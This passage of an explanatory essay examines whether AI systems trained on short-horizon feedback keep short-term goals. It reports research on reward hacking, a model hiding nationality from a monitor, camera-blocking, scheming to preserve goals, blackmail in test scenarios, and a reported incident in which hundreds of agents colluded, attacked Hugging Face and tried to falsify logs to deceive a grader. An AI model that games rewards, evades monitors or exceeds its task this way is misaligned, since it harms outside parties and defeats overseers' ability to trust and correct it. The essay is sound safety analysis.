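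METR also counts a task as long only if nobody could easily split it into independent parts. Solving 1,000 one-hour math problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Some of a manager's 12,500 decisions are similarly independent, such as approving routine expenses, and a model that can do short tasks could already make them. Others depend on what happened before. For example, a discount in the first year limits what the company can charge in the third.

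Performance on real work is also much lower. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, none of the models in METR's original study succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half of its tasks. Those models are old now, but Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* finds a similar gap in figures that OpenAI and Google published in late 2026. On real tasks inside the two companies, AI systems succeeded 80% of the time only on work of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests. Projections from METR's trend were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

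Part of this gap arises because METR bases its task times on contractors who are new to each task. By Naam's account, an expert in the field might finish up to ten times faster, so a task that METR counts as ten hours could be one hour of work for an employee who knows the project. The remaining gap suggests that skill at well-defined tasks carries over only partly to messy ones.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration mostly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies have concentrated their training. Progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to check, such as running a company.

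### When practice on short tasks extends to long ones

A small improvement on short tasks can make a model much better at long ones, even if it never trains on the long ones. If a task needs every step to succeed, a model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing 69 steps in a row. If practice on single steps raises its accuracy to 99.9%, it has an even chance of completing 693.

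This calculation assumes that one mistake doesn't make the next more likely. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers gave models the necessary knowledge and plan, so the models only had to carry out the steps. Models that didn't reason before answering made more mistakes at each step if they had already made some. Qwen3, an Alibaba model, stayed fairly accurate up to the hundredth turn when it reasoned before answering. So errors don't always compound, and reasoning before answering can make a large difference. But a company rarely gives a model the right plan in advance, as the researchers did.

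*Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines when a system trained to reach nearby goals can also reach distant ones. It can do so if it would take the same action towards a distant goal as towards a waypoint on the best route there. For example, a robot that has learned to cross one room can then cross a building by treating each doorway as a nearby goal.

Building a company can also be divided into intermediate goals, or waypoints. Developers could train a system to get a new company to 200 loyal customers within a year, using results from that year. In navigation, a map shows which doorway leads to the exit, but nothing similar shows which first-year companies will be worth $20 million after five years. Someone has to choose the company's waypoints using a value function, old records or the judgment of executives who had little feedback themselves. If they choose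 badly, the system may become very good at reaching one-year goals that don't lead to long-term success.

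## Do systems trained on short feedback keep short-term goals?

If five-year results are too slow to train on, developers will probably train AI managers on results that arrive within days or months. Some researchers expect this to make the managers safer too, because a system rewarded only for this week's results would seem to have no reason to scheme for next year's. Whether they are right depends on how closely the time span of a system's goals follows the time span of its training feedback.

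The training horizon is how long after an action its results can still affect the reward. If the investor rewards an AI manager every Friday for that week's profit, and nothing that happens later changes the reward, the training horizon is one week. The goal horizon is how far ahead the trained system's own goals extend. One manager might raise this week's profit because that is its only goal, while another might do it so that the investor will trust it with a hundred companies next year, and both would earn the same reward on Friday.

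A system trained on short feedback can still understand the distant future. Language models spend most of their training predicting the next token, yet they can explain how a recession spreads over several years. An AI manager trained on weekly profit might therefore be able to write a five-year plan. The safety argument requires only that the AI has no long-term goals of its own.

### A coding system that writes its own tests

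Barak and Edelman argue in the last two of their six claims that short-term training and short-term goals are linked. Claim 5 is that some powerful AI systems will learn from short-term objectives, even if people later use them for long tasks. This is partly because long tasks give a weak training signal, and partly because a system learns so much before anyone uses it. They estimate that a worker reads or hears about 2 million tokens a year. At that rate, a person would need 500,000 years to take in a trillion tokens of training data (the essay says 5 million, which is an arithmetic error). They therefore expect training to fix most of a system's basic abilities before it is put to use.

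Claim 6 is that short-term training will consistently produce a long-term goal only if that goal is correlated with the training objective or causally related to it. The paper's example is an AI programmer that earns a reward whenever its code passes the tests for a task. After training, its employer also lets it write the tests for its own future work. It could write one faulty test, accept a low score today, and then score well on easy tests for weeks.

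Suppose writing the faulty test lowers the system's score by 1 point today and raises it by 1 point on each of the next ten tasks. A system that maximised its total score would write the test. But training scored each task separately, so it never credited a decision on one task with points from another. Barak and Edelman conclude that the worry is unfounded.

They give a similar example from GPT-3, which was trained to minimise its surprise at each next token. After about ten repetitions of the word "blah", another "blah" is nearly certain. If ordinary text carries 3 bits of surprise per token and each of the first ten repetitions carries 16, then 1,000 tokens of ordinary text total 3,000 bits and 1,000 repetitions total about 160. A system that minimised its total surprise would write "blah" forever, but GPT-3 doesn't.

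GPT-3 is an easy case, however, because it learned from text people wrote, and its own repetitions were never added to its training data. In reinforcement learning, a system's early actions create the situations in which it earns later rewards. The developer has to make sure that those later rewards don't reinforce the early actions.

Claim 6 is also weaker than it may sound, because it is about when long-term goals would have to emerge, not when they could. Barak and Edelman are arguing against the view that nearly all powerful systems will have such goals, so they don't need to show that none will. In a footnote, they accept that a series of short training episodes could accidentally produce a system with long-term goals. They think preventing this would be easier than giving good goals to a system that developers had deliberately built to care about the distant future.

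Under their definition, a system has a goal if pursuing that goal is the simplest explanation of what the system has done so far, which makes such accidents hard to see. The manager who hopes for a hundred companies has so far only raised weekly profit, so an observer would conclude that it had a weekly goal until it got the companies.

### Why long planning makes control more worth attacking

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a 2024 article in *Science*, Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argue that the systems to fear are those that plan over long periods much better than people do. If such a system seeks reward that people can withhold, it has a strong incentive to take that ability away from them.

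Suppose an AI manager that escaped the investor's control would lose 10 points to the effort in the first week and gain 1 point every week, including the first. It would be down 9 points after one week but up 250 after five years, or 260 weeks. A manager that cared only about the current week would therefore leave the investor's controls alone.

Cohen and colleagues add that safety tests may not help, because a capable enough system could recognise a test and behave well until it was over. They therefore propose that governments forbid developers from building long-term planning agents that are capable enough to do this.

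How well a short goal horizon protects against misconduct depends on how much the misconduct lowers the score at first. If escaping control lowered the manager's score by only half a point, the manager would still come out half a point ahead in the first week. Short goals rule out schemes that take a long time to raise the score, but not cheating that raises it within the week.

### MONA: rewarding each step by its expected value

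Developers can try to enforce a short training horizon. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) present a method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), that does this without limiting the system to tasks that end quickly.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to choose the action a in situation s that maximises

r(s, a) + the expected sum of all later rewards.

MONA replaces the second part with a judgement:

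r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a).

Here r_I is the immediate reward, and r_A is an overseer's forecast of how much the action will help in the future. Suppose an AI manager proposes a contract that costs $50,000 now, and the overseer expects it to bring in $200,000 over three years. The manager receives a reward of $150,000 the same day. If the supplier goes bankrupt in the second year, the reward doesn't change.

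The forecast works like a value function, except that the overseer must not base it on the observed results of the system's own actions. The system can still learn to carry out long plans if each step looks useful to the overseer. But it gains nothing from an early step whose only purpose is to make a later reward easier to get.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three small environments designed to reward cheating. The first closely resembles Barak and Edelman's example. A language model writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code to solve it. A grader scores the tests from 0 to 1 for being valid and correct, but ignores whether they cover the hard cases. The code's score depends on how many of the model's own tests it passes.

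Suppose thorough tests and trivial tests both score 1, and the model's code passes 60% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. The total rewards are then 1.6 and 2. Ordinary training passes the later reward back to the first step, so it favours trivial tests. MONA scores the first step on its own, so both kinds of test earn the same reward. In the experiment, models given ordinary training had high measured scores, but their code did badly on a separate set of good tests. Models trained with MONA had lower measured scores but wrote better code.

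In the second environment, a model reviews loan applications. It first rewrites each application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the applicant using only the rewritten version. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicts the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicts it 70% of the time.

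With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summary. It described the finances of an English applicant more negatively than those of a Welsh applicant with identical figures. Its decisions were more accurate than they could have been without knowing nationality, yet it almost never triggered the monitor. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, its score fell sharply. The model trained with MONA made about the best decisions possible without nationality, and the swap hardly affected it.

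The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a grid on which a program pushes boxes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. Each box earns 1 point and each move subtracts 0.01. If pushing in one box takes 10 moves, the program earns 0.90. If it first blocks the camera and then pushes in both boxes, which might take 25 moves, it earns 1.75. Under ordinary training, the program learned to block the camera when training counted rewards far enough ahead. With MONA, blocking the camera used up a move and earned no approval, so the program pushed in only one box.

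In each environment, both methods used the same rewards. Once training stopped passing later rewards back to earlier steps, systems stopped learning tricks that depended on those rewards, which supports Claim 6. But the two environments with language models had only two steps each, and Farquhar and colleagues had told the programming model to write bad code at first so that training had something to improve. The results show that the mechanism works, but not that it would work for an AI manager making thousands of decisions.

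### What the overseer may look at

The method fails if results influence the approval. In one version of the loan experiment, the researchers scored each summary by how good a decision a frozen copy of a model made from it. The model in training couldn't cooperate with its own future self, because the frozen copy never changed, but it learned to send the frozen copy hints about nationality.

Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of producing the approval by how strongly they depend on results. In the safest, the overseer asks whether the action would help with the overseer's own plan. A somewhat less restrictive option is to judge whether the action looks useful even if someone else will complete the plan. An overseer who runs the system's plan in a simulator gives up most of the protection, and one who waits for the real results and passes them back recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.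 The investor would therefore lose most of the benefit of MONA by using simulated five-year results as the approval.

This restriction makes some good strategies hard to learn. In 2016, AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. A human overseer would probably not have approved it, so a program trained with MONA would have had difficulty learning it. An AI manager trained this way would similarly miss good business strategies that no overseer could understand in advance. It could still do better than the overseer, because people can often recognise a good plan that they couldn't have produced.

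The developer also has to decide how much counts as one step. An overseer can judge a single email, but an entire business plan could contain a series of tricks. MONA does not prevent tricks that fit within one step, such as code that looks up the expected answers to the tests. Farquhar and colleagues recommend steps no larger than the overseer can accurately evaluate. They wrote in January 2025 that developers of current systems should improve their monitoring before turning to MONA, which they intended for much more capable systems.

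A person can't score every step of a large training run, so developers would probably train a second model to give the approval. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports a small pilot of this approach. The table compares the pilot's best result with the published results for ordinary training and for MONA with perfect approval.

| Training | Blocked the camera and cheated | Did the intended task |
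|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with approval from a trained model | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety, because the program mostly failed to do anything useful. Heath trained it for 1,536 moves, whereas the original experiment used about a million. An episode can last 50 moves, so his program may have had time for only about 30 full attempts. He attributes the poor result to too little training, and with a longer run the program might have learned both the task and the cheat.

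MONA limits what training rewards, but Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a system may still carry out a multi-step trick for another reason, such as a character its developers gave it. A short training horizon therefore removes one cause of distant goals but leaves others, and developers may find it hard to keep the horizon short.

### How fixing small frauds could lengthen the horizon

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made this second point in a reply to Barak and Edelman. He agreed that AI systems will probably have their greatest advantage on short tasks. He disagreed mainly about what happens when companies try to get good work out of them.

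Suppose an AI system writes software for a company. The company can judge the code by reading it, which is process-based feedback, or by running it and watching what happens in the first hour. Running it will usually reveal more, especially if the system is a better programmer than its supervisors. Competition will therefore push companies towards using quick outcomes as feedback.

Training on quick outcomes rewards both code that works and code that only appears to work. A program that deletes error messages or hides complaints scores well in the first hour. A system trained on enough of these scores will learn to tamper with the measurements whenever that is easier than solving the problem.

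Weeks later, the company discovers some of the tampering, perhaps by phoning a few users or noticing that customers aren't coming back. The obvious remedy is to label those cases as failures and train the system on them.

The system can satisfy this new training by no longer tampering, or by tampering only in ways that nobody will discover later. The second option requires it to consider what the company will find out in a month, so its goal horizon has grown from an hour to a month. If the company then discovers some fraud after a year and trains on that too, the horizon grows again. Tampering that people never discover, or discover too late to correct, may survive every round.

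Christiano compares this to overfitting, in which a system learns the quirks of its training examples instead of the intended lesson. The company wanted a system that does nothing bad, but trained it only to avoid doing anything bad that people would notice. Christiano's wild guess, as he called it, was a 40% chance of a significant problem of this kind if developers kept using roughly the methods of 2022.

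This argument is consistent with Claim 6, because by the end of Christiano's story the company is training on results that arrive after a year, so a one-year goal is correlated with the reward. He argues that a company can lengthen the training horizon one correction at a time, without deciding to. A company using MONA would have to leave these late discoveries out of the reward, even though they would be its best evidence of what the system was doing wrong.

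The same thing can happen through selection, without any training on the late discoveries. Suppose a company tries 100 versions of a system. Ten are honest, 85 tamper whenever it brings an immediate benefit, and 5 have distant goals and tamper only when they are sure they won't be caught. Each yearly inspection catches 80% of the remaining versions that tamper for immediate benefit, and the company discards them.

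| Versions remaining | Honest | Careless cheats | Patient cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 85 | 5 |
| After one inspection | 10 | 17 | 5 |
| After three inspections | 10 | About 1 | 5 |

The inspections have removed nearly all the visible fraud, and two-thirds of the versions still in use are honest. But the share of patient cheats has risen from a twentieth to almost a third. The final mix depends mainly on how many honest versions and patient cheats there were at the start, which the company doesn't know.

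### Would companies let this happen?

Edelman replied that Christiano's story requires companies to ignore the problem he describes. Hiding all evidence of fraud is hard, even for a very capable system, so some of the damage would reach the company's managers and alarm them. He also compared a deceptive AI system to a dishonest employee or careless accounting. Companies take expensive precautions against both because, unlike with carbon emissions, they bear much of the harm themselves.

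Christiano accepted that dangerous tampering would almost certainly cause companies some expense and annoyance, and he didn't expect AI systems to be good at hiding it until training made them so. But he thought that any problem common enough to hurt profits would often be easy to train away, at least superficially. The company would then have no further financial reason to ask what the system had actually learned. He expected companies to adopt a real solution if it were fairly cheap. Otherwise, companies that accepted the superficial fix would have an advantage over those that didn't.

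They therefore disagree partly about whether warning signs lead to a cure or to better concealment. The loan experiment is a small example of concealment, since the model avoided detection by the monitor and kept using nationality. The example is imperfect because the model hid nationality even in a run where the researchers had accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded it for mentioning nationality. The researchers suspect that it already tended not to mention nationality before training.

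Barak suggested dividing the work between AI systems. One would write the code, another would look for bugs, and each would have its own simple measure of success, such as how quickly a website loads. Managers could then check each improvement without understanding the code. Christiano liked the idea of several systems checking one another, but doubted how far it would work. He compared it to people who know nothing about software supervising senior engineers who care only about looking good that day. The engineers would propose changes, criticise each other's proposals and suggest short tests, and the supervisors would have to decide whom to believe.

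### Goals that reach past the end of the episode

Christiano also described how long-term goals could survive even if the training horizon never grew. Suppose a system happens to acquire a long-term goal during training, such as making a particular company as large as possible. If it understands that training changes systems that score badly, it has a reason to score well to preserve that goal. A great many long-term goals would give it the same reason, so the reward can't distinguish between them and a simple wish to score well.

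The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined this possibility at length in *Scheming AIs* (2023). He defines an episode as the period over which training actually pushes the system to improve its results, which may differ from what the developer calls an episode. If the investor scores AI managers each Friday but keeps only the versions whose companies are still growing after five years, the episode lasts five years by his definition, because selection depends on results over that period.

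Carlsmith describes two routes to a goal that reaches beyond the episode. In the first, the goal arises for reasons unrelated to scoring well in training. A system that learns to value company growth may value it with no time limit, because nothing in its training taught it one. In the second, training produces the goal because it gives the system a reason to work hard at scoring well, so a change to the weights that creates the goal may raise the score.

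Training also works against long-term goals. A manager that cares about next year will sometimes spend money this week on something that pays off later, which lowers its Friday reward. Enough of these losses could remove the goal, but they occur only while the manager acts on it during training. Once the manager understands how training works, it can hide the goal by pursuing the Friday reward until training ends. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether training removes the goal before the manager understands its situation.

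Edelman gave another reason to expect short-term goals. A system whose goal is to score well can learn how from millions of episodes. A system with a distant goal must first work out that scoring well would serve that goal, and this extra step may put it at a disadvantage. He also pointed out that he and Barak would be wrong about powerful systems in general only if distant goals appeared extremely consistently.

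Christiano agreed that occasional deception would be much less dangerous than universal deception, but didn't think it would be harmless if developers couldn't tell which systems were deceptive. He estimated about a 25% chance that a serious problem of this kind would arise soon enough to matter and that simple remedies wouldn't fix it. Carlsmith also estimated roughly 25%, but for the related question of whether ordinary training methods would produce a scheming system, given that the system was goal-directed and sophisticated enough to scheme. Both figures are the writers' personal judgements.

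### When cheating on short tasks spreads

Later experiments have shown that short training can change behaviour far outside the training task. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) summarises a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which models that learned to cheat on programming tasks then began to misbehave elsewhere. Some sabotaged safety research or pretended to share their developers' aims.

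Jose and Stastny reproduced the spread with Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, along with hints about how to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests could run. After only 24 training updates, in the runs where the model had learned to cheat, it did so almost every time.

The researchers then put the models in unrelated situations. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that would monitor its thoughts. In another, it was an assistant at a trading firm and could frame a colleague for breaking the law, which would lead the firm to give AI systems a larger role. Across ten measures of misconduct, the models that had learned to cheat scored higher than those that hadn't.

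Each training episode was a single programming problem, but the blackmail and the false accusation would benefit the model only later. This is some evidence against the idea that short training keeps behaviour short-sighted. It is weaker evidence about goals, because the scenarios supplied both a motive and a method, and a model that had merely become less scrupulous might take the same opportunities without any lasting aim. The length of the episodes doesn't seem to have been the cause, since models trained in equally short episodes on repaired problems, which left no way to cheat, didn't show the increase.

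A simple remedy may be to tell models during training that cheating is acceptable. The models told this still cheated, but they misbehaved in other situations only about as much as models that had never learned to cheat. Another group tried this on other models and found no measurable benefit.

Jose and Stastny also tried to prevent the spread. Before the programming tasks, they trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that described cheating as a useful way to find faults in tests. The model adopted this view and defended it in debates. But after it learned to cheat, its misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had never seen the documents. A model's stated beliefs can therefore be a poor guide to how further training will change it. An investor who asked an AI manager how far ahead its goals reach would face the same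 problem.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Most evidence of misconduct by AI systems at work involves systems trying to complete their current task. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which AI systems clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of these, the system both overstepped its task and acted deceptively. METR (2026) found in a June progress report that systems facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to seem to have finished. The models that formed cartels in simulated vending businesses fit the same pattern. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which a system had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

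That finding is only partly reassuring, because a system waiting for a better opportunity would also have done nothing yet. The assessment behind it, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), covered systems inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It was also limited because the companies could redact information about themselves, and any of them could have withdrawn without the public finding out.

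In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened. OpenAI had given each system a separate computer security exercise and meant to keep the systems apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack.

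Many of these systems had exercises that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. To pass anyway, they began working together to deceive the grading program. According to METR, they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. Some had recognised that the attack went beyond their assigned task. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions, because they expected the grader to read them.

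Each exercise had a clear goal and a clear end, but the systems still went beyond their task. To get a score that they could receive within days, they organised hundreds of others and attacked an outside company. Misconduct took little enough effort to bring a reward in that time. If their goals were short-term, that didn't limit how many people they could harm or how much planning they would do.

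The incident doesn't show that short training had given these systems distant goals. Nearly everything METR describes fits a wish to pass the current exercise. The exception is that some systems risked failing their own exercise to gather information for the group, which a system that cared only about its own score would seem to have no reason to do. But some of these systems believed they had already ruined their chances of passing, so they may have had little to lose. They may also have learned during training to cooperate, without having any plan for the future.

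METR's investigation concentrated on one week in July and excluded earlier incidents during training, so it can't show how the systems came to behave this way. To isolate the effect of the training horizon, a developer could train two copies of a model on the same tasks, rewarding one for each day's result and the other for each month's. The developer would then offer both copies a chance to give up some reward now for an advantage after the episode ends. If they chose differently, that would be good evidence that the training horizon affects how far ahead a model's goals extend. If neither copy took the offer, the developer would still have to ask whether they had recognised it as a test.

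## What is lost if AI systems stay weaker at long-term decisions?

Suppose AI systems become excellent at work where they can practise and see results quickly, such as programming and negotiation, but remain much weaker at choosing a company's strategy. Barak and Edelman think little would be lost, because even a very intelligent system can't do much better than a sensible person at decisions whose results are years away. If they are wrong, people would miss out on better decisions about drugs, schools and companies. People might also follow bad long-term advice from systems they had come to trust on short tasks.

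### Why intelligence may matter less at long range

In Claim 1 of their essay, Barak and Edelman argue that better information processing brings diminishing returns the further ahead a decision reaches. Their main analogy is the weather. Over days or weeks, forecasters who simulate the atmosphere on large computers do much better than those who use simple methods. Further ahead, small differences in today's conditions lead to very different weather, so even the best forecast is close to the seasonal average. Barak and Edelman believe economic forecasting works similarly.

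Forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock's first rule for aspiring forecasters is to concentrate on questions of middling difficulty, because a rule of thumb is enough to predict very regular events, while even sophisticated statistics do no better than guessing on very erratic ones.

A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose a company's monthly sales vary around a fixed average, and x is the gap between this month's sales and that average:

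x(t + 1) = 0.9 × x(t) + a random shock.

An expert who knows this rule forecasts that 0.9^k of today's gap will remain after k months. A beginner forecasts either that sales will stay the same or that they will return to the average, whichever is more accurate over k months. The table gives both forecasters' average squared errors as a percentage of the normal variance in sales.

| Months ahead | Beginner's error | Expert's error | Expert's advantage |
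|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 19% | 1 point |
| 6 | 94% | 72% | 22 points |
| 12 | 100% | 92% | 8 points |
| 60 | 100% | Almost 100% | Less than 0.001 points |

The expert's skill is most useful for forecasts about six months ahead and worthless beyond five years. A far more intelligent forecaster with the same information would do no better, because the expert's forecasts are already the best that information allows.

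In the model, sales always return to the same average. The AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy objected that wealth and technology have instead kept growing for a long time. Barak replied that a simple trend captures most of the predictable part of such growth and that the rest is noise.

But a manager can affect distant sales without forecasting them. If a manager's decisions make a company grow by an extra 0.5% a month, the company will be about 35% larger after five years than it would otherwise have been. This might take hundreds of small decisions, each based on a forecast of only a few weeks. This weakens the analogy with the weather, which forecasters can't change. It also suggests that AI systems with only short-range skill could run some companies well for years.

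Claim 1 also applies less to results that are slow but regular, such as heart damage that a drug causes after ten years. A better scientist might be able to predict the damage. AI systems may be weak at such predictions because they have few results to learn from, not because the results are unpredictable. In medicine, people could die because of this weakness.

### What executives' test scores show

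Barak and Edelman also look at the people who make long-term decisions now. They reproduce figures from Dal Bó and colleagues on Swedish men, who took cognitive tests when they entered the army. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, and lawyers and judges about 0.9. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored 0.85, members of parliament 0.7 and mayors 0.6. Yet the executives earned about three times as much as the doctors.

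If fast information processing were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1% in that ability, about 3 standard deviations above average. They accept that companies might do better with smarter executives, but doubt that companies that pay executives so much would overlook such candidates.

Christiano called this the weakest point of Barak and Edelman's essay. He argued that executives are still unusually intelligent, and that a single test misses other mental abilities only loosely related to it. He added that experience matters a great deal and that companies don't always choose the best candidate. He thought executives' high pay and ability to move between companies were evidence that their mental ability does affect results. Barak and Edelman had cited Steve Jobs's success at Apple but not at NeXT as evidence that leadership skill doesn't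 transfer well.

A calculation shows how little the average scores can settle. Suppose that test scores have a correlation of 0.3 with skill as an executive, and that large companies choose people who are 3 standard deviations above average in that skill. If both follow a joint normal distribution, the expected test score of these executives is

0.3 × 3 = 0.9 standard deviations above average,

which is close to the Swedish figure. The executives would then be exceptional at their jobs, and their test scores would still be lower than those of doctors.

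A correlation of 0.3 could also matter a lot for AI. If it reflects a causal effect that continues beyond the human range, a system 10 standard deviations above average in this ability would gain 3 standard deviations of executive skill. That would make it as skilled as those executives even if it were average in everything else. Nobody knows whether the effect continues that far.

In the Swedish data, scores also rise with company size, from 0.4 standard deviations above average for executives of companies with 10 to 24 employees to 0.85 for those with at least 250. *Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, which uses the same data, finds that executives' scores also rise modestly with their companies' assets and their own pay. We would have less reason to expect this pattern if intelligence made little difference to long-term decisions. But executives also negotiate, hire and give speeches, so the pattern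 doesn't show that intelligence helps them choose strategies.

### A human executive with AI advisers

Barak and Edelman compare two firms, one led by a human chief executive who has AI engineers and advisers, and one run entirely by AI systems.

In the first firm, an AI adviser might simulate what would happen if the company sold a product at a loss, and explain how the lower price should increase market share, which the human executive can measure. The executive would make the decision and later judge the result.

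In the second firm, the AI executive might follow a strategy that looks bad for years and that it can't summarise. Barak and Edelman compare this to a chess program that sacrifices its queen because it has found an answer to every possible reply. Shareholders would have to trust the AI executive until the strategy succeeded.

If a competitor could respond in ten ways each month, a one-year plan would have to allow for a trillion (10¹²) possible sequences of responses. An AI executive would also have to guess what competitors might do, whereas a chess program knows which replies the rules allow. Barak and Edelman see little evidence that such elaborate plans would work in business, and doubt that boards would trust them blindly. They acknowledge less evidence for AI advisers on strategy than for AI engineers.

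A human executive could still benefit from plans that no human would have thought of, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Barak and Edelman point out that undergraduates can now learn quantum mechanics, though people took thousands of years to discover it. An AI adviser might similarly teach an executive why a surprising strategy should work.

The history of chess is less encouraging for human executives. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams that combined people with chess programs consistently beat programs playing alone. Barak and Edelman note that no major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero's release, presumably because the human players could no longer contribute anything. Business is harder to calculate than chess, so human executives may remain useful for longer.

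Shareholders might replace human executives with AI systems that are only slightly better at strategy. A firm that grows by 12% a year will be about 43% larger after twenty years than one that started at the same size and grew by 10%. Barak and Edelman's argument against a takeover requires only that AI executives have no overwhelming advantage, which would not be enough to ensure that people stay in charge of companies.

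### Why people might keep the strategic choices

People might also keep making long-term decisions themselves even if AI systems become very good at them. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that competition gives people strong reasons to hand over fast decisions but little reason to hand over strategic ones. A missile-defence system or a stock-trading program has to respond faster than any person can. A company's board can take weeks to choose a five-year strategy, so it loses little by making the final choice itself.

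Drexler adds that a system able to make excellent decisions could instead suggest excellent options. People could then choose among them, weighing costs, benefits and risks in ways they may be unable to specify in advance. A strategy chosen slowly can also allow fast action later. American officials, for example, have revised their nuclear strategy over decades, but it includes plans for an immediate counterattack. Drexler therefore expects senior decision-makers to keep their authority unless someone more powerful removes them.

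Having an AI system list options for people to choose from works best if the options are all good or if people can tell which one is best. Suppose a system lists five strategies, one worth $20 million and the others $5 million each. A board that can't tell them apart and chooses at random will get $8 million on average. If the system can identify the best one, the board can ask for its recommendation, but then the system is effectively making the decision. A system that is weak at long-term decisions may not be able to identify the best strategy either, and all five may be bad.

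### Advice that works and advice that persuades

Drexler also distinguishes between optimising advice for its actual results and optimising it for the results it would have if the client followed it. Suppose an adviser considers a plan that would earn a client $3 million but carries some risk. The client has a 40% chance of accepting the plan if the adviser describes it honestly, but a 90% chance if the adviser hides the risk. The adviser could also flatter the client with a plan that would lose $1 million, which the client has a 95% chance of accepting. The table shows the average reward for each kind of advice, counting rejected advice as zero in the first row.

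| What the reward measures | Good plan, described honestly | Good plan, with its risk hidden | Bad plan that flatters the client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results | $1.2 million | $2.7 million | −$0.95 million |
| Results if the client follows the advice | $3 million | $3 million | −$1 million |
| Whether the client accepts the advice | 40% | 90% | 95% |

If developers reward an AI adviser for the results of its plans, it learns to hide risks, because a plan that the client rejects gets no reward. If they score it only on the results of advice that clients follow, it gains nothing by hiding risks. If they reward it for getting its advice accepted, it learns to recommend bad plans that clients will accept.

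For a five-year plan, developers would have to wait five years to use either of the first two rewards, but they would know within days whether the client accepted the plan. Drexler warns that competition may favour the most appealing advice even when it is harmful, just as competition for attention often favours false news stories.

The second reward is also hard to estimate from business records because owners might follow advice to expand mainly when demand is already strong, as with the second shops.

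A researcher could test whether convincing advice is good advice by randomly assigning 800 companies to two AI advisers, 400 to each. By the estimate used earlier, that would be enough to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations in the companies' final values. The researcher would know within a week which adviser the owners found more convincing, but would need five years to learn which one had helped more. By then, developers would probably have replaced both advisers with newer models.

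The football betting experiment shows, over a shorter period, how convincing a bad plan can look. A client who saw only the models' profitable tests on past seasons would have had good reason to invest.

Drexler revisited his report after the release of GPT-4. He thought its general picture of AI systems as providers of services still fitted well, although language models were very different from anything he had expected. He had imagined many specialised systems, but a single language model could translate, write code and answer medical questions. He now thought that general-purpose agents might be easier to build than he had believed, and that developers would probably build them even though AI services had made them less valuable. He didn't revisit his argument about strategic choices. He said that the situations he had described involving advice had not yet occurred, and suggested consulting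 several different advisers that don't cooperate with each other.

Consulting several AI advisers would help if they made different mistakes. But if developers trained all of them to win clients' approval, they might all recommend the same flattering plan.

### When only the measurable improves

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) raises a worry that goes beyond advice. He argues that machine learning will make people much better at reaching goals they can measure quickly, but will help much less with other goals.

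His first example is persuading a voter called Bob to support a candidate called Alice. A campaign can try many messages and keep those that work. Helping Bob work out whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants is harder, because no one can quickly measure whether the help succeeded. Reducing the number of crimes that people report is also easier than preventing crime, and getting people to say they are satisfied is easier than helping them live good lives.

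Organisations already favour goals they can measure, and Christiano expects AI to make this worse. Police forces might create a false sense of security, and companies might raise profits by manipulating their customers. At first, people would notice these problems and choose better measurements. As the systems became more complicated, people would have to rely on AI to find and correct the problems, and they would train that AI on quick measurements too.

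Christiano calls the result a "slow-rolling catastrophe", in which people gradually lose the ability to direct society. It would be hard to recognise, because many people would get richer for a while and experts would disagree about whether anything was wrong. A country that slowed down could fall behind its rivals economically and militarily.

Carl Shulman replied in the essay's comments that this middle stage would probably not last. He argued that if people had AI systems that mostly did what they wanted, they would use them to build better ones and undo much of the damage. Christiano thought that people would most likely solve the problem well enough to avoid a catastrophe, and his essay describes what he expected if they didn't.

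### A school that keeps improving its scores

Suppose a school spends 20 hours a week on tested subjects and 5 on debates, group projects and reading for pleasure. AI tools plan the lessons, and the school rewards whatever raises test scores by the end of each term. The tools learn that each hour they move from debates and projects to tested subjects raises scores by 2 points.

Suppose that each extra hour spent on tested subjects raises pupils' adult earnings by 0.5%, because they learn more mathematics. To make room, the school first gives up its least useful hour of other activities, which lowers adult earnings by 0.2%. Giving up the next four hours, one at a time, lowers them by a further 0.4%, 0.6%, 0.8% and 1%.

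| Hours moved | Rise in test scores | Change in adult earnings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 points | +0.3% |
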